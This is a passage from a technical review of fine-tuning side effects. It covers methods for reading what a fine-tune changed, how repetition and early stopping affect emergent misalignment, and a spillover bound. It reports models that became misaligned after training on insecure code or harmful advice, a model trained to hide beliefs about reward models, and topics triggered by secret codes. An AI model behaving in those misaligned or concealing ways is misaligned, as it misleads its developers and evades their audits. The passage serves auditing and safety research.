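Minder and colleagues also used the averaged difference as a steering vector. Adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations at every position exaggerates the shift caused by training. They used the largest strength at which the answers stayed coherent, and gave the model 20 everyday prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice began with "Triple the risk to make returns?", and a model that had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers wrote "a cozy cat coffee".

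The steered answers were much closer in meaning to the training data than ordinary answers. They show what the shift represents, but not how the model normally behaves, so someone who sees investment advice in a steered joke still has to check whether such advice also appears without steering.

### How often an investigator named the subject

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from generated documents, including the baking and Relyvrio claims that Slocum and colleagues used. Six had emergent misalignment from bad medical, financial or sports advice, and one was the cat-loving model. The other six played a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word without saying it.

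An automated investigator based on GPT-5 then tried to identify what each model had been trained on. It could ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. One version also received the Patchscope and logit lens words and the steered answers, while the other received only ordinary answers to the same prompts. A judge graded each conclusion from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant roughly the right subject and a 4 required substantial detail.

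| Investigator | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper's abstract describes the last column as an improvement of more than 30 times, but that ratio means little because a 1% rate among 33 models reflects so few successes. The 39% also depends on the investigator's skill. When the investigator was GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model, it identified only 12% of subjects without activation differences and 97% with them. The differences are most useful to an investigator that isn't good at choosing questions. They helped least with the guessing-game models, which readily revealed the game when questioned.

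### The overfitting explanation

Every document in the baking dataset is about baking, so a model can reduce its loss by favouring baking in every context. The dataset has no examples on other subjects where doing so would increase the loss. Training on archaic bird names allowed a general persona to form for the same reason. Minder and colleagues regard the constant shift as a form of overfitting, which means fitting the training data in a way that makes predictions on other data worse.

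To test this, they removed the shift and measured the change in loss. They replaced the part of each fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of a vector along $\bar{\delta}$, and $I - P$ keeps the rest. For example, if $\bar{\delta}$ is (3, 0), the fine-tuned activation is (5, 2), and the original activation is (1, 3), then the new activation is (1, 2).

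Replacing activations along the direction of the shift raised the loss on the training documents in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping to predict them. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, as the overfitting explanation predicts. For Gemma 3 1B, the loss on web text rose slightly, but replacing activations along unrelated directions had a similar effect. Gemma's activations had probably changed so much that any replacement disrupted the model, so its result on web text is not clear evidence for or against the overfitting explanation.

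### What mixing in ordinary text does to the traces

If the shift comes from data that is all about one thing, adding unrelated text should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web pages into a fixed set of 40,000 documents of false facts. Adding just one web page for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. With two web pages per document, the steered answers were almost no closer to the training data than unsteered ones.

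In Llama 3.2 1B, mixing in the smallest amount of web text reduced the traces to the level of the untrained model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This loss was smaller in the other two models. Training on fewer documents also weakened learning of the false facts. Blocking the shift by removing the activations' component along it at every training step left most of the trace in place, and it made the subject harder to identify in only one of three models.

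Full fine-tuning left slightly stronger traces than LoRA did, so the traces are not a by-product of LoRA.

A side effect can persist even when the trace is weak. Mixing ordinary conversations into the harmful-advice datasets made the traces fade, but much of the emergent misalignment remained. The subject of the advice affected the amount of misalignment far more than the mixing did.

### What narrow test models can show

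Much of the research on side effects uses models deliberately fine-tuned on one narrow behaviour, so that researchers know what a method should find. Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be unrealistically easy to read. Ordinary chat training, which covers a wide range of conversations, left little or no clear trace in three models. Adapting vision models to biomedical images, food or remote sensing left only a faint trace. The trace of a narrow subject could even mask that of chat training. When the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat models with base models from before chat training, the investigator identified the narrow subject about as well as before.

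A method's success rate on narrow test models is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on a commercial model with varied training data. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the test models' training data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. Claims that a side effect exists are better supported, because emergent misalignment persisted after the mixing. The method should work well for developers whose own datasets are narrow, because their models resemble the narrow test models.

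### Diff Mining

Activations are not the only place to find the traces. Minder and colleagues noticed that the words they recovered became more relevant in later layers and were clearest in the last one, just before the model computes its word scores. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare those scores directly. For each token $v$ that could follow a text $x$, they calculate

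$$\Delta_v(x) = z_v^{\text{tuned}}(x) - z_v^{\text{original}}(x)$$

where $z$ is the score before softmax. The simplest version of the method then works as follows:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and read the most frequent ones.

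A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would appear in about 0.07% of the lists. In the cat-loving model, "cats" appeared in 11.7%. The method can detect that a word has become more likely even when it remains very unlikely. If the probability of "cats" rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, its score rises by about 2.3 relative to the other words, but someone reading a few thousand answers would probably never see the word.

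Kocher and colleagues' method, Diff Mining, requires both models' scores for every token, but not their activations or weights. The models must also divide text into the same tokens. On versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the baking documents, Diff Mining found more relevant words than activation differences did at every proportion of web text mixed in, up to two pages per document. The trace therefore survived the mixing, even though it became hard to find in the activations. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the comparison used the logit lens instead of the stronger Patchscope and covered one subject in one small model.

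A harder test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One claim was that they prefer recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining produced words related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". The choice of text affected which changes were visible. Spanish and other non-English text produced colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish, and mathematics questions produced "odds".

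The researchers had the full list of claims when they matched words to them. An investigator who saw only "decimal" would not learn of the model's belief that reward models prefer numbers with a decimal place, though such words are good starting points for questions.

When a dataset has several subjects, a second version of the method separates them. It arranges the largest score increases in a table $M$, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

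$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ records how strongly each group appears at each position. For a model trained on false claims about baking and code comments, one group contained culinary words and another contained programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the generated documents' headings, which nobody had intended to teach the model.

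### Recovering sentences from output probabilities

Isolated words leave a lot to guess. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the two models' probabilities to generate whole passages in which the fine-tuning is exaggerated. They give each possible next token $w$ the score

$$s(w) = (1+\beta)\log p_{\text{tuned}}(w) - \beta\log p_{\text{original}}(w)$$

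with $\beta$ normally set to 1. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "cake" and "weather" a probability of 0.2 each, while the original gave them 0.02 and 0.2. The formula turns these equal odds into ten to one in favour of "cake". To avoid nonsense, it considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the fine-tuned model's favourite.

The researchers leave out the chat formatting and start from an empty prompt or a single word, such as "The" or "In". They generate ten passages from each of five openings, and a language model summarises what the passages have in common.

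They tested this method on the 20 false-fact models from Minder and colleagues' study, with a stricter grading guide that rewarded exact names and numbers. It averaged 4 or higher on 16 of them, whereas activation differences averaged 2.42 across all 20. It took 17 seconds per model instead of 48 minutes. Three of the four averages below 4 came from the largest model, Qwen3 32B. Other settings raised that model's average to 4.36, but the researchers could identify them only because they knew the right answers.

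A Dr. Elena Rodriguez also kept appearing in the passages, as a baking researcher in one model and a specialist in Roman concrete in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her, and she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents in four of the five datasets. In the baking dataset, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the generated passages, so how often something appears in the passages is a poor estimate of how often it appears in the data. Developers who still have their dataset can search it for any name the method recovers.

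### Training a model to describe its own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) aim to get an answer in plain words from the changed weights. They train a LoRA addition, called an adapter, that makes a fine-tuned model answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"

The training data consists of many fine-tuned copies of one original model, each with a known change. If copy $M_i$ has the correct answer $y_i$ to question $q_i$, the adapter $A$ minimises the average loss on those answers:

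$$L(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\left(M_i \oplus A,\; q_i,\; y_i\right)$$

where $M_i \oplus A$ is the copy with the adapter added. Only the adapter changes during this training. Because the same adapter has to work with every copy, it cannot simply memorise one answer. Afterwards, the developer adds it to a new fine-tuned model and asks the same question.

In the first experiment, each of 4,760 fine-tuned copies mentioned a hidden topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, although it never saw the codes. Asking the fine-tuned models directly scored 1.21, and guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Although trained only on rank-1 LoRA models, the adapter also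 worked well at higher ranks. On fully fine-tuned models, it did less well for Qwen3-4B but performed strongly for Gemma3-4B.

In the second experiment, each copy was trained on 100 invented stories about one news event, and the adapter had to supply the headline. After training on 8,760 copies, the adapter scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

Each adapter failed when Goel and colleagues used it on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news events and the news adapter 1.22 on hidden topics, about the same as asking the model without an adapter. An adapter still gives an answer for a kind of change it wasn't trained on, so a developer could easily mistake a wrong answer for a finding. Another adapter, trained to report the secret codes themselves, got none of 100 right for any of the five models tested, so the method can reveal what a model does under a hidden condition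 without revealing the condition.

Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for thousands of labelled models. They consist of one network that describes an activation in words and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the describing network the difference between two models' activations, although it had not been trained on such differences. The descriptions named the secret word for most of the guessing-game models. On models with emergent misalignment, the method did better than questioning alone but worse than the best diffing methods. Each autoencoder works only with one original model and its fine-tuned versions, and the study used existing autoencoders for four models.

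### Choosing a method by access

The developer needs the same access to both the original and the fine-tuned model:

| Access | Method | Also needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | An investigator asking questions | Many prompts | Misses most subjects and details |
| Scores for every token | Diff Mining | The same tokens in both models | Gives words without their meaning in the data |
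| Probabilities for every token | Exaggerated passages | Prompts without chat formatting | Settings may not suit large models |
| Activations | Patchscope and steering | A search for the right strengths | Weak after training on mixed data |
| Weights | A trained adapter | Thousands of fine-tuned copies | Fails on unfamiliar kinds of change |

Someone who has the weights can use every method. Diff Mining is a good first step because it is simple and does not require guessing the right prompts. Exaggerated passages can then show how the words fit together. Activation differences take longer, but they provide a vector that can be removed to test whether it causes a behaviour. An adapter makes sense mainly for a company that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly and wants to check for one kind of change each time.

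### Checking for false readings

All these methods can produce words that have nothing to do with the dataset. In Gemma 3 1B, Patchscope produced programming terms at the first position even from the original model's activations. One test dataset was about code comments, so the judge counted those terms as relevant. For a model given ordinary chat training, the judge accepted seven Chinese phrases, such as "on this basis", as signs of chat data. Kocher and colleagues found that mixing more web text into the baking data often boosted pornographic words, perhaps because the web text contained them or because it undid earlier training that had suppressed them.

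Running the same method on a control model fine-tuned on neutral text would expose many of these errors. If the data under study included web text, the control's should include the same web text. With invented figures for Diff Mining, the share of positions at which each word appears might be:

| Word | Fine-tuned model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| "cake" | 12% | 0.1% |
| "professional" | 9% | 3% |
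| A vulgar word | 8% | 8% |

The baking data clearly explains "cake" and is unrelated to the vulgar word. It may explain part of the rise in "professional", but a second pair of models trained with another seed would make that more certain.

With activations, the developer can subtract the control's average difference from the fine-tuned model's. The original model cancels out:

$$(\bar{h}^{\text{tuned}} - \bar{h}^{\text{original}}) - (\bar{h}^{\text{control}} - \bar{h}^{\text{original}}) = \bar{h}^{\text{tuned}} - \bar{h}^{\text{control}}$$

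Subtracting the control removes whatever shift the two kinds of training share. It can also introduce traces of the control's own data, with the sign reversed, so the control should be trained on text that covers many subjects.

The judge can also introduce error. Minder and colleagues gave their judge the training subject when they asked it which words were relevant, and GPT-5 mini accepted more words than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. In a stricter test, the judge sees the word lists without the models' names and chooses the subject from five options. If it picks baking for the fine-tuned model in every run but only about one time in five for the control, the result probably reflects the fine-tuning data. The words that pass can then go into a probe set to test whether the model also uses them where they don't belong.

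## Choosing how often to repeat a text and when to stop training

A developer who finds a side effect in testing can often reduce it by repeating each example fewer times or stopping training sooner, without changing the subject of the dataset. "More training" can mean more exposures to the same text, more distinct texts or more training steps. These have different effects, and changing the number of epochs changes both the exposures to each text and the number of steps.

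### Separating repetition, variety and steps

If a dataset has $N$ distinct examples, training lasts $E$ epochs and each step uses a batch of $b$ examples, the number of steps is

$$S = \frac{NE}{b}$$

Doubling the epochs doubles both the exposures per text and the steps. To hold the steps fixed while increasing repetition, researchers use fewer examples for more epochs. With batches of eight:

| Distinct examples | Epochs | Total exposures | Steps |
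|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 750 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 6,000 | 750 |
| 500 | 12 | 6,000 | 750 |

*Emergent Misalignment* reports that, among models trained on insecure code for the same number of steps, those trained on fewer distinct examples were less misaligned. So repeating 500 examples twelve times does not produce as much misalignment as training once on 6,000 different ones.

One possible reason is that once a model has memorised a text and gives each next word a probability of 0.98, further exposures barely change the weights. Memorising 6,000 varied examples is harder, and a general shift in behaviour lowers the loss on all of them. Slocum and colleagues' results on false facts fit this account, because models inferred a fact's consequences much better after training on varied documents than after training on paraphrases.

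The comparison does not show that extra epochs on the same dataset are harmless, because extra epochs add training steps as well as repetition. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced an average misalignment rate of 31.9% after the first epoch, 33.0% after the second and 33.5% after the third, so nearly all of the effect came in the first epoch. In most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (2026), misalignment rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the training-task loss fell, so halving the loss from 0.4 to 0.2 would add about as much misalignment as halving it again to 0.1.

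Extra epochs can also make a safeguard fail. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises selected internal features during training. The method kept misalignment low for one epoch, but the misalignment returned when training continued.

### Priming after three exposures

Priming needs very little repetition. In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues included the same text in at least 20 consecutive steps, which is far more concentrated than ordinary fine-tuning. To test a more realistic schedule, they also showed a small PaLM 2 model the text only once every $K$ steps, with ordinary instruction data in between. For values of $K$ from 1 to 50, texts with improbable keywords still caused more priming than texts with probable ones. When the text appeared every 20 steps, this pattern was already clear after three presentations.

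Fine-tuning on a small dataset repeats texts on a schedule similar to the experiment's. With 160 examples and batches of eight, an epoch takes 20 steps, so in three epochs the model trains on each text three times, about 20 steps apart. With 400 examples, the gap is about 50 steps. A developer who cuts training from five epochs to three should therefore not expect to avoid priming, and would do better to look for improbable keywords before training. The experiment does not cover larger datasets, where hundreds of steps pass before a text is repeated.

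### How many epochs the task needs

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, in separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. Loss on held-out examples was lowest at about two epochs, and by eight it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. A model judge's scores for task performance, however, held steady or improved.

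Training for more epochs sometimes made models worse at following explicit instructions, such as a word limit. On IFEval, which tests this ability, Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on customer support and 0.34 after eight. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and task, including some that used LoRA.

New examples were better than repeated ones. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with the same number of exposures drawn from 10,000, held-out loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Even with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four epochs were still worse than one or two.

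Training on long worked solutions gave the opposite result. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that, for the same number of updates, training on 400 solutions for 128 epochs beat training on 51,200 solutions once by 12 to 26 percentage points on mathematics and science questions. Much of the gain came from the models learning to finish their answers. Olmo3-7B completed 24% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch and 89% after 32. The best amount of repetition also depended on the model. With the number of updates still fixed, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy peaked at 29.1% with eight epochs and fell to 12.4% with 128.

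Kotha and Liang found that they could repeat the target data 64 times before their small models overfit. No single number of epochs suits every task, and held-out loss is an unreliable way to choose one, since it rose in two of these studies while task performance held up or improved. Side effects need separate tests. Kopiczko and colleagues tested for forgetting with MMLU and found less from repeating 200 examples than from the same number of updates on new ones. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so it would not detect the loss of instruction-following that O'Neill and colleagues measured.

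### Overtraining within a single epoch

Side effects can grow late in training even when no text is repeated. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on 5,400 examples of insecure code, for one epoch of about 40 steps. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment.

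Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds tested. Three others were significantly more misaligned with one seed. The count of two depends on a strict threshold, which Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed on one seed ($p = 0.051$). GPT-4o also showed the effect. Larger models tended to be more affected (correlation 0.67), though this correlation depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters.

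Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and measured how much of the task each had learned. If $c$ is a model's score for writing secure code, which falls as it learns to write insecure code, progress at checkpoint $k$ is

$$\text{progress}_k = \frac{c_{\text{start}} - c_k}{c_{\text{start}} - c_{\text{end}}}$$

If the score falls from 90 to 36 by step 8 and ends at 30, the model has made 90% of its progress by step 8. They then looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly more misaligned than the secure one. The table gives that step, out of 40, and the task progress by then:

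| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8 (93.3%) | Step 8 (100%) |
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24 (96.6%) | Step 12 (75.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No significant effect | Step 28 (87.2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | No significant effect | Step 32 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | No significant effect | Step 36 (98.5%) |

Stopping at these points kept 93% of the task learning on average, at least 90% in five of the seven cases, and three quarters in the worst case. Each example appeared only once, so the late misalignment came from more steps on new examples, not from repetition.

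Early stopping does not always remove the problem, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, so stopping early had partly hidden the problem. DeepSeek-V3.1, by contrast, resisted these prompts about as well as its control did.

Early stopping failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 38.6% of the task progress, and none could keep 90% of that progress while staying aligned. This is partly because the test's sentences about harm and safety overlap with what the training taught. Scores on TruthfulQA, which is further from the training subject, fell in seven of the 12 models. Early stopping could prevent this fall while keeping at least 90% of the task progress in four of the six cases analysed.

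### Repeated solutions and later training

A model can pass its tests when training ends and still be fragile. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base with LoRA on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Each copy trained for 140 steps of 32 examples, and then for one more epoch on general instructions unrelated to mathematics. The last two columns show accuracy on held-out problems:

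| Training data | Exposures per solution | Before the extra epoch | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 problems, one solution each | 7.7 | 95.4% | 86.0% |
| 4,480 problems, one solution each | 1 | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| 579 problems, a new solution each time | 1 | 94.6% | 95.0% |

The third copy lets us distinguish the effect of repeating exact texts from the effect of having few problems, which the insecure-code comparison does not. It saw the same few problems as the first copy, equally often, but lost nothing, so the damage to the first copy came from repeating the exact texts.

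In two further sets of runs, the effect went in the same direction, but its size varied widely. In a harsher test with triple the learning rate in later training, the extra loss from repetition ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. In the same test, a copy that had seen its solutions about three times lost almost nothing, while one that had seen them five times lost 9.5 points. Five steps of training on new solutions closed 98% of the gap, so the model had not forgotten how to reason.

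Sheikh proposes a partial explanation based on how LoRA works. If later training changes the two small grids by $\Delta B$ and $\Delta A$, their product changes by about

$$\Delta(BA) \approx B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A$$

so the larger $B$ already is, the further the same step in $A$ moves the model. Repetition had made $B$ about twice as large, and later steps moved the weights 1.6 times as far. Merging the addition into the model and starting a new one prevented the loss in the ordinary extra epoch. It did not fully prevent it in the harsher test, so some of the fragility lies elsewhere.

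Writing a new solution for each exposure prevented the damage whenever later training continued the same LoRA adapter. Mixing 6.25% of the old solutions into a gentle round of later training cut the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1. The model already had the skill tested in these experiments. When Sheikh taught it an unfamiliar skill, multiplication in base 7, repetition mainly reduced learning. The model solved 37.9% of new problems after training on repeated solutions and 66.3% after training on distinct ones.

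### Training on a predecessor's outputs

Developers also repeat material indirectly, by training each new model on text that the previous one wrote. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether this makes a trait grow from one generation to the next. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) They gave a model one of seven traits, such as flattery, mystical bliss or a superstitious belief in luck. They then had it answer everyday questions, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, and repeated the cycle. They counted a trait as growing if, in the fourth cycle or later, it scored at least 15 points out of 100 higher than in the first trained model.

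Traits mostly stayed level or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Where a trait did grow, small changes to the experiment could stop it. Belief in luck grew when the first dataset had 24 examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. It also failed to grow in all ten reruns of the 24-example experiment with new seeds for the later cycles, whereas flattery grew again in five of ten. Growth also tended to ruin the answers, and the model with the strongest belief in luck wrote little except emojis.

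The main exception was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. In every cycle, Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones, and continued training from the latest weights. Traits then grew under a wide range of settings, often while the answers stayed coherent. Restarting from the original model each time removed nearly all the growth.

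For a company that retrains its original model on the previous version's answers, a trait persisting is therefore a bigger concern than a trait growing stronger. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 cycles. The experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so they are weaker evidence about large commercial training runs.

### Repeated text in pre-training

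Research on repetition began with pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on mostly unique text plus a small part repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that it made up 10% of the text seen in training, made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one with 400 million. Repeating text a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny sample very many times. The damage peaked in between, at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero. The researchers suspect that memorising this intermediate amount of text uses up much of the model's capacity.

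Repetition harmed the models' ability to copy text most. When repeated text made up 3% of the training data and was repeated the most harmful number of times, models predicted a paragraph repeated in the prompt only as well as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the drop in performance was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most 15%. Repetition also damaged induction heads, the parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it.

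Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, regardless of size. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead used more text for larger models, as developers now do. They again found the most damage at intermediate repeat counts. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst at about 155 repeats, where it performed only as well as a model trained without repetition using 67% of the computation.

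Across six model sizes, the most harmful repeat count followed

$$R_{\text{worst}} = 2.31 \times 10^{10}\, N^{-0.96}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size roughly halves the worst repeat count. The formula cannot hold for very large models, since above about 60 billion parameters it gives less than one repeat. Nor do its numbers carry over to fine-tuning, which starts from a model that has already learned to copy and generalise. The finding is still a reason for caution when a developer adds many copies of a few favourite examples to a larger dataset.

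### Repetition, tone and concept geometry

There is little direct evidence on how heavy repetition affects tone or the geometry of concepts. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth rose for two epochs and then levelled off, but each epoch added training steps as well as repetition. Sheikh's measurements come closest to showing what repetition does inside a model. About eight passes over the same solutions changed the adapted weights by 2.0% to 2.8%, while in all copies of the model trained for at most three passes, the change was no more than 1.2%. Training on the repeated solutions also lowered the log-probability of the original model's own reasoning by 0.111 per token. Neither measurement shows whether particular concepts moved closer together.

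A suitable experiment would use answers in a distinctive tone, such as old-fashioned politeness, on many everyday subjects. It needs four datasets that all give 6,000 exposures:

1. 6,000 questions with one answer each, seen once.
2. 2,000 questions with one answer each, seen three times.
3. 500 questions with one answer each, seen twelve times.
4. 500 questions with twelve differently worded answers each, seen once.

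Each dataset needs a control with the same questions and plain answers of similar length. With three seeds, that makes 24 training runs. The researchers would measure the log ratio between polite and plain versions of unrelated texts, changes in similarity between chosen pairs of concepts, and CKA relative to the variation between seeds.

If the third dataset shifted tone or geometry more than the fourth, repeating the exact wording would be responsible. If the two datasets had equal effects that differed from the first dataset's, the small number of questions would matter more. The researchers should also compare models that show the polite tone equally often on the training subjects. Shorter runs on each dataset would show how the number of training steps affects the results.

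### Warning signs

The clearest sign of too much repetition is that the model reproduces its training data word for word. A developer can give it the first 20 words of 100 training texts at a temperature of zero and count how often it continues with the exact next 30 words. The same test on 100 similar texts left out of training shows how many matches come from stock phrases. A more sensitive measure is token accuracy, the share of training tokens that the model ranks as most likely. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment with Olmo3-7B, token accuracy was 75.7% after one epoch and 98.0% after sixteen.

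Near-zero training loss is a related sign. At a loss of 0.02 per token, the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 98%. Damage peaked near this point in Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, and accuracy stopped improving near it in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, so further epochs add little even where repetition helps.

Rising loss on held-out text means the model is fitting details of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. The held-out texts should not be near-copies of the training texts, or their loss will keep falling as the model memorises the training texts. A rise is a reason to run the side-effect tests, though the model's performance on the task may still be improving.

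A side effect can occur without any of the three signs. Schreiber and Goldstein trained their models on each example only once, which leaves little opportunity for memorisation, yet some of the models became misaligned.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer therefore needs to test behaviour during training as well as at the end:

1. Before training, set the lowest acceptable task score and the largest acceptable side effect.
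2. Save about eight checkpoints in the first epoch and a few in each later one, and save a control model at the same steps.
3. Score every checkpoint on held-out task examples and on the side-effect questions.
4. Discard any checkpoint whose side effect could plausibly exceed the limit, then choose the one with the best task score.
5. Repeat the chosen training with a new seed and test it on questions that played no part in the choice.

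The fourth step is stricter than looking for a checkpoint with no significant difference from the control. Suppose 5 of 100 answers from a checkpoint are misaligned, compared with 1 of 100 from the control. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 8.7 percentage points. The difference is not significant, but the checkpoint fails if the limit is three points, because the true increase could be almost nine. With 12 misaligned answers in 1,000 against 10 in 1,000, the interval runs from −0.7 to 1.1 points, and the checkpoint passes. If there are several answers per question, a bootstrap over questions is safer.

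The new seed matters because the last safe checkpoint can differ between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer who stopped both runs at step 24 would have released one misaligned model. Stopping somewhat before the apparent limit allows for this variation.

Most training runs gradually lower the learning rate towards the end, so a checkpoint from the middle has not been trained at the lowest rates. In a single comparison by O'Neill and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 0.15 on IFEval after eight epochs at a constant rate and 0.39 after eight epochs with a falling rate, at almost the same held-out loss. Once tests have identified a good stopping point, it makes sense to train again with the rate reaching its minimum at that point, and to test the result.

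When a commercial service does not provide intermediate checkpoints, the developer can compare complete runs with fewer epochs or a lower learning rate. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so a developer with a different dataset would need to test several.

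## Predicting side effects from the dataset

Testing checkpoints reveals a side effect only after the developer has paid for the training. Knowing beforehand which datasets are risky and what to test for would be cheaper. Mathematics can explain why some side effects are hard to avoid, but it does not yet predict what they will be, so practical forecasts depend on reading the data, measuring activations or observing what the same data does to other models.

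### Why changing one output changes others

Fine-tuning on one input also changes the outputs for other inputs that depend on the same weights, as the example of joy and polluted water showed. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a minimum size for this effect in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*.

A model with two weights illustrates the idea. Its output is the first weight times the first input number, plus the second weight times the second. If training raises the output at the input (1, 0) by 1 with the smallest possible weight change, it adds 1 to the first weight and leaves the second alone. The output at (0.6, 0.8) then rises by 0.6, although that input was not in the training data, while the output at (0, 1) does not change.

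In a larger model, let $g(x)$ be the gradient of the output at input $x$, which lists how much the output rises for a small increase in each weight. (In the two-weight model, $g(x)$ is just $x$.) Fine-tuning moves the weights along combinations of the training examples' gradients, and all such directions form the examples' tangent space, $T$. The tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ measures how strongly other inputs respond to movement within it:

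$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v \in T,\; v \neq 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[(g(x) \cdot v)^2\right]}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

For each direction in $T$, the formula averages the squared change in output that a step of length one causes on the inputs the developer wants to leave alone. $\gamma^2$ is the smallest of these averages. If $T$ has only the direction (1, 0), and the other inputs are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), equally often, then the squared changes are 0.36 and 0, and $\gamma^2$ is their average, 0.18.

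Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the average squared change in output on the other inputs. Under certain conditions, they prove that

$$\text{spillover} \geq c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r \rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

where $r$ lists the errors that training has to correct on its own examples, $\sigma$ is the most that a weight change of length one can alter the outputs on those examples, and $c$ is a constant. The more the training has to change its own examples, and the greater the overlap, the larger the unavoidable change elsewhere. In the two-weight model, $r$ and $\sigma$ are both 1 and $c$ is ½, so the bound is 0.09, which is exactly the spillover that occurs.

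Developers often try to limit side effects by keeping the weight changes small, for instance with a low learning rate or a penalty on movement. The example shows why this may fail. The change (1, 0) is already the smallest that fits the training example. Halving it to (0.5, 0) halves the side effect at (0.6, 0.8) but also halves the intended effect. A larger change in a different direction does better at that input:

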